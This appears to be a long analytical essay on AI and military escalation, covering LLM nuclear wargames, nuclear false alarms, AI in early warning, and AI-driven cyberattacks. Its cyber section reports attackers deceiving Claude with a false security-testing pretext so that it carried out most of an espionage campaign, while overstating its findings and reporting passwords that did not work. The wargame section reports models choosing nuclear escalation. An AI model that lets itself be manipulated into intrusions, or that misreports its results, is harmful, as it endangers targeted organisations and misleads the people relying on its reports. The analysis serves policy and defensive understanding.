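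They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. This is a serious gap, because a government in a crisis wants to protect something as well as avoid a war. If restraint made a country lose, its leaders might remove the instruction that produced it.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers, and measured who won. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

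In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use against forces in the field. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent lowered its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. The models had eight options for making concessions and never chose any of them.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately started one, and the other two, which involved GPT-5.2, resulted from a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into a full-scale attack. Such accidents are part of the worry about flash war, because an automated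 opponent would respond to what it detected rather than what its rival intended.

In a simulated crisis about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game reached threats of full-scale nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. Whether systems escalate in response to each other therefore depends on which systems meet, and a state that tests its model against a copy of that model could be misled about how it would behave against a different one.

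GPT-5.2's restraint also put it at a disadvantage in open-ended games. It won none of them against the other models, which learned to exploit it. In games with a deadline, such as a crisis that had to end by turn 12, it won 75 per cent. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 stands for tactical nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out war. These games are the closest the study comes to examining time pressure, but the models had as much opportunity to reason in them as in the others. The pressure came only from information that the game would soon end and that they were losing. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' storylines.

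The game's rules probably account for part of the aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. A player that made a concession while its rival attacked would therefore lose ground, whereas in a real crisis a government can sometimes gain by making a concession, as both superpowers did over Cuba in 1962. Payne did not compare the models with human players, but he notes that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier simulated clash between the United States and China.

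He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models have since replaced the three he used. As he notes, nobody proposes letting a language model decide on a nuclear launch. His results matter more for staff who ask a model to assess an opponent or draft options. If the model tends to recommend force when time seems short, officers with little time to check its advice may become more inclined to use force.

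### Slow weapons and political choices

The main objection to the idea of flash war is that much of war is slow. Aircraft need hours to reach distant targets, ships need days, and both have to return for more weapons. American strikes on Iran slowed after the first day, even though headquarters were using AI. An automated exchange can destroy what is within reach, but it becomes a war only if leaders send more forces, and they can choose not to. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute because he thought the likely deaths would be disproportionate.

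This objection is convincing against the most dramatic claim, that machines could fight an entire war while their governments look on. It is less convincing against the smaller claim that a fast exchange could start a slower crisis. For example, two drone swarms might meet over a strait and fight for three minutes, and one side might lose its drones and a patrol ship with 40 sailors. Its leaders would have hours or days to decide how to respond, but they would be doing so after those deaths, with fewer defences in the area and no certain way of knowing whether the other side meant to attack.

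That uncertainty could last. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists the difficulty of telling a machine's error from a deliberate attack as one of the main ways automation drives escalation. The government whose swarm fired first might truthfully say it was a mistake and not be believed. Laird adds that a state which fears losing at machine speed has a reason to strike first or to widen the war while it still can. In that case, people would escalate the conflict at the usual pace of a crisis after an automated exchange that lasted minutes.

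The smaller claim is more plausible because the feedback has to last only until somebody has died, and neither the size of the stocks nor the flight time of long-range missiles prevents that. The danger is also less specific to AI, since single shots and collisions have started crises for as long as there have been navies, and leaders have usually contained them. AI would add to that danger if it made such clashes more frequent, more destructive or harder to explain.

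It is not known whether uncrewed systems will make military clashes more frequent. No one dies when a drone is shot down, which makes it easier for a government to hold back, as Trump did when he called off airstrikes after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. For the same reason, a government may be more willing to send drones close to an enemy's forces. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War* (2026) notes that earlier research suggests uncrewed systems have some influence on leaders' willingness to use lethal force, but that the effect remains unclear.

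## Nuclear warning and the pressure to strike first

A government that has just lost a ship in a clash it does not understand may wonder whether a worse attack is coming. If both sides have nuclear weapons, each also knows that the other is wondering the same thing. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could reason their way into war. He compared them to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

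### When striking first seems to pay

Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, striking first costs it *a*, and being struck first costs it *b*. If the state believes there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack, waiting costs it *p* × *b* on average. Striking therefore pays when

*p > a/b*

With *b* at 100 and *a* at 60, a leader should strike only if an attack seems more than 60 per cent likely. If better intelligence lets the state destroy more of its rival's missiles on the ground, retaliation would do less damage. If *a* falls to 30 as a result, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A warning that puts the chance of attack between 30 and 60 per cent would then justify a strike when previously it would not have, even though nobody wants war any more than before.

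The rival becomes more nervous too. It stands to lose more of its forces if it waits, so its *b* rises. If *b* goes from 100 to 150 and *a* stays at 60, its threshold drops from 60 to 40 per cent. A secure second-strike capability raises the threshold towards 100 per cent, because the victim can retaliate just as hard after an attack, so striking first brings almost as much loss as being struck.

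The formula assumes that striking brings the same loss whether or not the rival was about to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a more general version that weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from waiting by mistake. In the example these losses are 60 and 40, so a leader would strike only if the odds of an attack were above 60 to 40, which is the same 60 per cent threshold.

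In Schelling's model, fear of the other side's fear matters less than the burglar story suggests. Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally, and chose payoffs that put the threshold for attacking at 50 per cent. When that chance was 20 per cent for each side, both still preferred to hold back, and knowing about each other's worries did not change that. Once either side's chance passed 50 per cent, both attacked, without their fears gradually building on each other.

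They did build up when he added imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence, which makes an attack by mistake more likely. Its rival has to allow for that risk and does the same. Both would be safer with less sensitive settings, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to enforce an agreement to use them, because the settings depend on things an outsider can't inspect, such as how long a commander will wait to be sure.

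### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

How long an American president could wait depends mainly on the missiles' flight time. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructs the timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the missiles |
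| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a call |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews authenticate it and unlock their missiles |
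| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

A missile attack would take 26 minutes from first detection to first explosion. Checking the warning takes 3 minutes, communication 6 and execution 10, leaving 7 for the decision. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate the decision time at less than 10 minutes, while NTI, a group working to reduce nuclear risks, estimates 2 to 3 at best. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In October 1979, a warning system reported such a launch off Oregon, and Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. The report was false, but the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

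Presidents face this deadline because the United States keeps the option to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has landed. Russia knows where the missile silos are, so missiles that stay in them may not survive. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group, points out that missiles on submarines at sea are not vulnerable to attack, so there is no such pressure to launch them. In Blair's timetable, the submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first explosions.

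A president who let the seven minutes pass could therefore still retaliate. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama expressed doubts about relying on quick launches. Neither changed the policy, perhaps to avoid conflict with the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

### What an alarm means

A leader with seven minutes to decide needs to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Over a billion days, the sensor would catch 999 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. Any one alarm therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, even though the sensor hardly ever makes a mistake.

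An independent second sensor with the same detection rate and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm would confirm 998 of the 999 real attacks and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 50 per cent. If only the first sensor reports one, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

The same sensors give very different results in a crisis, when an attack might have a chance of 1 in 1,000 each day:

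| Evidence | Chance of attack on an ordinary day | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
| Both sensors report an attack | 50% | 99.9% |
| First reports an attack, second is silent | 0.001% | 1% |

On an ordinary day, a leader with a threshold of 30 per cent would strike after both alarms, but one with a threshold of 60 per cent would not. The second sensor is most useful in a crisis, when the first alarm alone would lead either leader to strike. About 9 in 100 first alarms in a crisis would be false, and waiting for the second sensor would show nearly all of these to be false.

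In Blair's timetable, satellites detect the missiles first, and ground radars detect them between minutes 10 and 15. Waiting for the radars could use up five of the president's seven minutes. A president who felt unable to wait would be deciding on satellite data alone.

The calculation also depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared fault made the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms on an ordinary day would mean only about a 2 per cent chance of attack.

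### The 33-minute alarm of June 1980

A shared fault of this kind caused the American alarm of 3 June 1980. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD, the command that collected data from all the sensors, reported that none had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down.

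The warnings continued, and at 2:31 the display in Nebraska showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines. By one account, everyone was convinced that the data were wrong. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference at a level that could include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58, after 33 minutes, by which time a real Soviet missile would have landed.

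The false alarm was caused by a faulty computer chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the line was working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The displays in Nebraska and at the Pentagon both relied on this computer, so neither could confirm the other. The satellites and radars, which were independent of it, showed no missiles.

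Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see the sensor data but kept following their checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. But no one came close to launching a missile, and they took only steps they could reverse. In an earlier incident, in November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Officers dismissed it in less than six minutes because the satellites and radars disagreed, according to the defence secretary's account, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

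NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment produced false data two or three times a year, much more often than in the example above. At that rate, and with the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, an alarm would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being real. Officers who had seen a few such alarms had good reason to doubt the next one.

### Petrov and the Soviet launch procedure

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then several more. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, but its computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see a launch in the satellite's images. Petrov also thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later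 found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig disagrees, and told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the computer had already passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that several command centres above Petrov would have assessed it. More importantly, the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. Its leaders could respond to an alarm with a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one, but they would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

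Podvig's account is more convincing because it rests on how the whole system worked, although he acknowledges that there are almost no Soviet documents on accidents and that much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews. Petrov's judgement still had value, because he used evidence the computer had ignored, the small number of missiles, and could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm.

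The Soviet Union had practical reasons for preferring to wait. Its radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and adding satellites did not change that. The military also believed that enough of its missiles would survive an attack for it to retaliate. To make sure someone could order them to fire, it built Perimeter, a system that used rockets to broadcast the launch order directly to the silos. A reserve command post could send this order if the leadership had issued the preliminary command, nuclear explosions had occurred and the post had lost contact with the leadership.

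The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a bunker sending the order to retaliate. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. According to Podvig, Soviet planners discussed such a mode in the 1980s, but the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to be patient, because a leader who expects retaliation even after his own death has less need to act on a doubtful alarm.

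### AI in the warning system

AI could be used in this process to recognise a missile launch in sensor data. Horowitz warns that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and that an adversary might hack or deceive it. He also warns that a force that trusted it completely might cut watch officers. Those who remained could come to rely on it too much, as people did with other automated aids in the experiments on automation bias. Podvig adds that officers in 1980 gave weight to a display of random numbers, and he thinks a sophisticated AI assessment would be harder to dismiss. A call to headquarters would not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

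Horowitz also gives reasons not to worry. Armed forces are generally reluctant to field unreliable machines, and software might prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Faster recognition could also give leaders more time. If software cut the checking in Blair's timetable from 3 minutes to 1, and the notification and briefing from 6 minutes to 4, the president would have 11 minutes instead of 7, and could use the extra time to question advisers and study the options before the radar reports arrive.

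This is a real benefit, but software cannot make the radars detect missiles any sooner, because the missiles first have to come into view. The president would still have only two to seven minutes after the radars reported. The effect also depends on where in the system engineers put the AI. If it analyses only the satellite data, the radars remain an independent check. Merging the satellite and radar data into a single assessment may be more accurate on average, but one flaw in the program could corrupt both sources at once, and the president would see what looked like two confirmations. Schelling had already noticed that some improvements in warning could leave both sides with more false alarms, because they change how sensitive each side chooses to make its system.

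### Finding launchers and submarines

AI could also make a state more willing to strike by helping it find its rival's weapons. Many nuclear missiles are carried on trucks or submarines to make them hard for an attacker to find and destroy. Horowitz describes how drones could watch the trucks for long periods while software combined the drones' pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass. Task Force Ocean, a project of the US Navy's research office, aimed to train software to track better than people do.

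Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that non-nuclear weapons might paralyse or limit a state's retaliation, which could create a reason to pre-empt. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an introduction to the same debate, stresses the combination of widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional missiles. A state might be more willing to attack a rival's nuclear forces if it could do so without using a nuclear weapon.

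The main objection is that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still miss it. If a launcher truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile lands 30 minutes after a drone spots the truck, the truck could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If AI saves 15 minutes of analysis, the area shrinks to a quarter of that, which is still more than 300 square kilometres. To do better, the attacker has to track the truck continuously and redirect the missile in flight, despite the defender's decoys, tunnels and jamming.

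An attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers at once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of hitting each of 20 launchers, its chance of hitting them all is only 12 per cent, and on average two survive. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A planner who had read such an estimate would have to be very confident in the tracking software to recommend a first strike.

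Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, yet they have little room for batteries and equipment, and communicating through seawater is difficult. Horowitz judges that watching even the known routes of British and Chinese submarines would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. He adds that the threat would be more serious if AI and these other technologies progressed faster than most experts expect.

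For these reasons, a disarming strike against a large nuclear power is unlikely to succeed, but a state with a few dozen launchers and poor air defences has less reason to feel safe. It also doesn't know how good its rival's software is. It may respond by dispersing its missiles, putting them on higher alert or giving more people authority to fire them. All of these make the missiles harder to destroy, but higher alert and wider authority also make a mistaken launch more likely.

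### Losing a conventional war too quickly

AI in conventional weapons could have a similar effect. A nuclear-armed government that expected an attack like the first day of the 2026 war against Iran might fear losing its leaders, or its links to its missiles, before it could make a considered decision. Horowitz thinks this fear could encourage launch on warning or pre-delegation, in which a government authorises field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, than on slower, deliberate thought.

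Pre-delegation eases the pressure on leaders in the capital by spreading it among more people. If ten commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10 per cent. The physicist Theodore Postol sees this danger in Russia, whose leaders might have no time to assess an alarm. He told Washington Monthly for *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) that they would have to delegate authority to be sure of retaliating, at the risk of a "gigantic, spasmodic launch". In the same article, Podvig agreed that Russian radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites.

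Russia's published doctrine has moved towards launch on warning. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about a ballistic missile attack. A 2024 amendment extended this to the "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". That wording, as Podvig quotes it, is not limited to nuclear weapons, so it could cover a large conventional air attack of the kind AI is making easier to plan. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. The geography that led Soviet planners to wait has not changed, and he suspects that the basic procedure is also the same.

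Horowitz's objection to this route is that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, often under stress and at short notice. A state whose army is collapsing can still deter attack with the nuclear missiles in its submarines and silos. The objection is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share radars, headquarters or communication links. An attacker that destroys a radar to protect its bombers may also blind the system that would warn of a nuclear strike, and the defender cannot easily tell which the attacker intended.

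### Confidence in retaliation and confidence in machines

Horowitz uses two kinds of confidence to reconcile the arguments on each side. One is a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is of this, the less it gains from fast but unreliable AI, and the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

The Soviet record supports Horowitz. Planners who believed that enough missiles would survive chose to wait for explosions and left the fully automatic mode unused. The American record fits less well, because the United States has kept the option to launch on warning for decades even though nobody is known to be able to track its submarines reliably. This concerns alert policy rather than AI, so it does not refute him, but it shows that a secure country can keep a risky practice out of habit or to avoid a bureaucratic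 fight.

AI may also weaken the confidence that is supposed to restrain its use. A state that comes to believe software can find its submarines has more reason to take the risks of using AI. Horowitz allows for this, so his theory predicts restraint only while states believe their submarines can stay hidden.

The other kind of confidence is trust in the technology, which he expects to pass through three stages:

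- **Overconfidence:** Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage, because officers may believe a false warning and leaders may take chances in a crisis on the strength of surveillance that is not as good as they think.
- **Mistrust:** the system has improved, but people remember its failures. They may then ignore a tool that would have given them time to expose a false alarm.
- **Calibration:** with experience, people's expectations come to match what the system can do.

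By this reasoning, the same warning software could make a crisis more dangerous in one decade and safer in the next. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when a technology is exciting enough to deploy but still has serious unsolved faults. He also suggests that a little too much mistrust could be useful when detecting missile attacks. Podvig's history supports this. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. Low trust in the equipment helped keep false alarms from becoming worse.

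Calibration may be harder to reach in nuclear warning than elsewhere. Officers see plenty of false alarms and can learn how often a system raises them, but they have never seen a real nuclear attack, so they can't learn from experience how often the system would miss one or how it would behave during one. Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. His stages have no dates, and a failure can return a technology to the mistrust stage, so they are best used to work out what could go wrong at a given time.

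### What governments have promised

Horowitz notes that France, Britain, the United States and China have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The three Western states did so in a joint paper in July 2022 for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. China did so in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. That agreement was the most significant of these steps because it was between two rivals, but it was a political statement without inspections, and Biden left office two months later. Horowitz does not list Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea among the states that have made this promise.

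States with the least reason to automate nuclear launches can most easily promise to keep people in charge of them. No government seems eager to let a program order a launch, but Horowitz expects the states most afraid of losing their leaders or missiles to be the least willing to sign such a promise. A promise to keep people in charge of launches also barely covers the software used to detect an attack. The Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop went further, because it covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them, and "informing" presumably includes early warning. Under that rule, an officer would still have to review an AI system's reports before they reached the president. But officers also reviewed a computer's reports in June 1980, and they took 33 minutes to end the alert.

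## AI-driven cyberattack and the time left to respond

In June 1980, American displays showed thousands of missiles because a chip had failed. If an intruder had changed the same numbers on purpose, the duty officers would also have needed to know who had done it and why. Software can act in fractions of a second and no radar shows an intruder approaching, so the claim about machine speed looks strong in cyberattack. But parts of a cyberattack are still slow, and AI has not sped them all up equally.

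### Four clocks

Preparation is the time an attacker needs to find a flaw in the target's software and work out how to use it. Spread is the time the attacker takes to get from the first machine to others on the same network. Containment is the time the defender needs to notice the intruder and shut it out, which may include repairing the flaw. Attribution is the time investigators need to establish who was responsible, with enough confidence for a government to act.

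Faster preparation does the most damage when repair is slow. If both sides learn of a flaw on the same day, the defender is exposed for

*exposure = time to repair − time to prepare an attack*

Suppose a defender needs 60 days to repair a flaw and an attacker needs 50 days to prepare to exploit it. The defender is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's preparation to 10 days, exposure rises to 50 days. A defender who could repair the flaw in 8 days would be safe in both cases.

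The number of machines an intruder captures likewise depends on how fast the intruder spreads and how fast the defender responds. If the defender takes four hours to respond, an intruder who takes over another machine every 98 minutes will have captured two more, and one who does so every 29 minutes will have captured eight more. If each captured machine can also attack others at that rate, the totals, including the first machine, are 4 at the slower rate and 256 at the faster one. A defender who responds within 20 minutes loses only the first machine at either rate.

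Attribution usually takes longer still. A government under a fast attack therefore has to choose its first responses before it knows who is attacking.

### How fast intruders spread

CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal intruders fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds, too little time for anyone to respond by hand.

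These figures don't show how long an intruder takes to reach anything valuable. They also leave out government spies, who may prefer to move slowly and stay hidden. CrowdStrike profits when customers worry about fast intruders. It can also average only the intrusions it sees, so a change in its customers or in the gangs attacking them could shift the average.

CrowdStrike also reported an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks, but that does not show that AI made attackers faster. The company's average had already fallen to 62 minutes by 2023, which accounts for just over half of the drop since 2021. AI could do little hacking by itself at that time. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* notes that no model could complete certain advanced test tasks before April 2025. Stolen passwords and better ready-made tools are more likely causes of the early fall. AI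 may have contributed to the later fall, but the average combines intrusions with and without AI, so it cannot show by how much.

No government appears to publish a comparable average, but the British government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can get through a simulated network by themselves, one machine after another. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the tests are better evidence of what AI can do than of how quickly it would get through a defended network.

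### A spying campaign run mostly by software

The best-documented case of AI carrying out most of a real attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators falsely told Claude that it was helping legitimate security firms test their defences. They chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

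The operators still approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. Keeping a person in the loop delayed these attackers by only a few minutes at each stage, whereas the argument for delegation is based on the assumption that waiting for human approval puts a force at a disadvantage.

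Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though the models involved are now more than a year old. The company uses the case to argue that defenders need AI like its own. That gives it a reason to stress how capable the attackers were, which makes its admission that most of the attacks failed more convincing.

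Containment was much slower than the attack. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but needed ten days to map the full extent of the operation. The longest single task in Anthropic's examples, searching a database and sorting its contents, took Claude between two and six hours.

### Mythos Preview and a criminal exploit

AI has also shortened the time needed to prepare an attack. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems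 first.

In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on whether the model deserved this treatment. It distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On about 15 sets of test tasks, mostly in building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

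Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this work probably came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

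Anthropic and its partners used the ability shown in these results for testing and defence. A month after the announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a case closer to an attack. Criminals had an exploit for a zero-day flaw in a popular system administration tool and planned to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the plan before anyone used the exploit.

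Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This evidence is indirect, and Google sells security services. The zero-day exploit bypassed only the second step of a login, so the attacker needed a valid password first. Google also saw groups linked to China and North Korea using AI to look for flaws. One group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

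### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Its developers had known of an underlying flaw since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit it or a good way to fix it. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took less than two weeks to find a way to exploit it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

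| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif starts an AI-assisted audit at the PHP Foundation's request |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher identifies an exploitable flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Information about the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repair |
| 23 October | Attackers begin a campaign that breaches 25 servers |

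The audit found an exploitable flaw in 12 days, and the repair took another 71. A second firm, Wiz, found a related flaw during that time. If criminals had started the same search on 30 July and kept the result secret, they might have had months to use it. However, Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human, not the AI, decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

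Attackers moved quickly once the news was out. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, counted thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the repair came out, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Attempts are a poor measure of harm, though. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* found that, of about 250,000 early requests from tools named after the flaws, about a third carried labels describing them as defensive checks.

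Repair was much slower. Almost a week after the release, 11.2 million of the services that showed their PHP version were running a fixed one and 32.5 million were not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Some of the 32.5 million may have been safe, because suppliers can repair an old version without changing its number. But most servers were running a version whose last regular update was four years earlier.

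Many experts expected a disaster because so many targets were exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but by mid-November only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. An exploit that works in a laboratory often fails elsewhere because servers arrange their memory differently, and many of the exploits in circulation were AI-written code that did not work.

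In the most serious published case, the security firm Dream attributes the breach of 25 servers to Chinese attackers. Some of the servers reportedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the attackers could get from first contact to lasting control of a machine in under 15 minutes, and that the operation was not automated. Skilled people with prepared scripts can therefore be very fast without AI running the attack.

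Fear of the flaws caused more visible disruption than the known break-ins. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider disconnecting anything they could not repair. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites down, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site carrying its advice on the flaws. Disconnecting was reasonable when nobody knew how reliable the exploits were, but it shows that an attacker can interrupt public services just by making an attack seem likely.

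### The case that AI favours defenders

The PHP episode also supports the view that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Defenders found the exploit first and had two months to prepare a fix. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the period when organisations can use the most advanced models on their own software before attackers have models as good. Mythos Preview's partners had a similar head start. If the trend Epoch AI measured continued, other models would have caught up by about November 2026.

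Defenders have some lasting advantages too. A company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Google uses one AI system to find flaws and another to repair them automatically.

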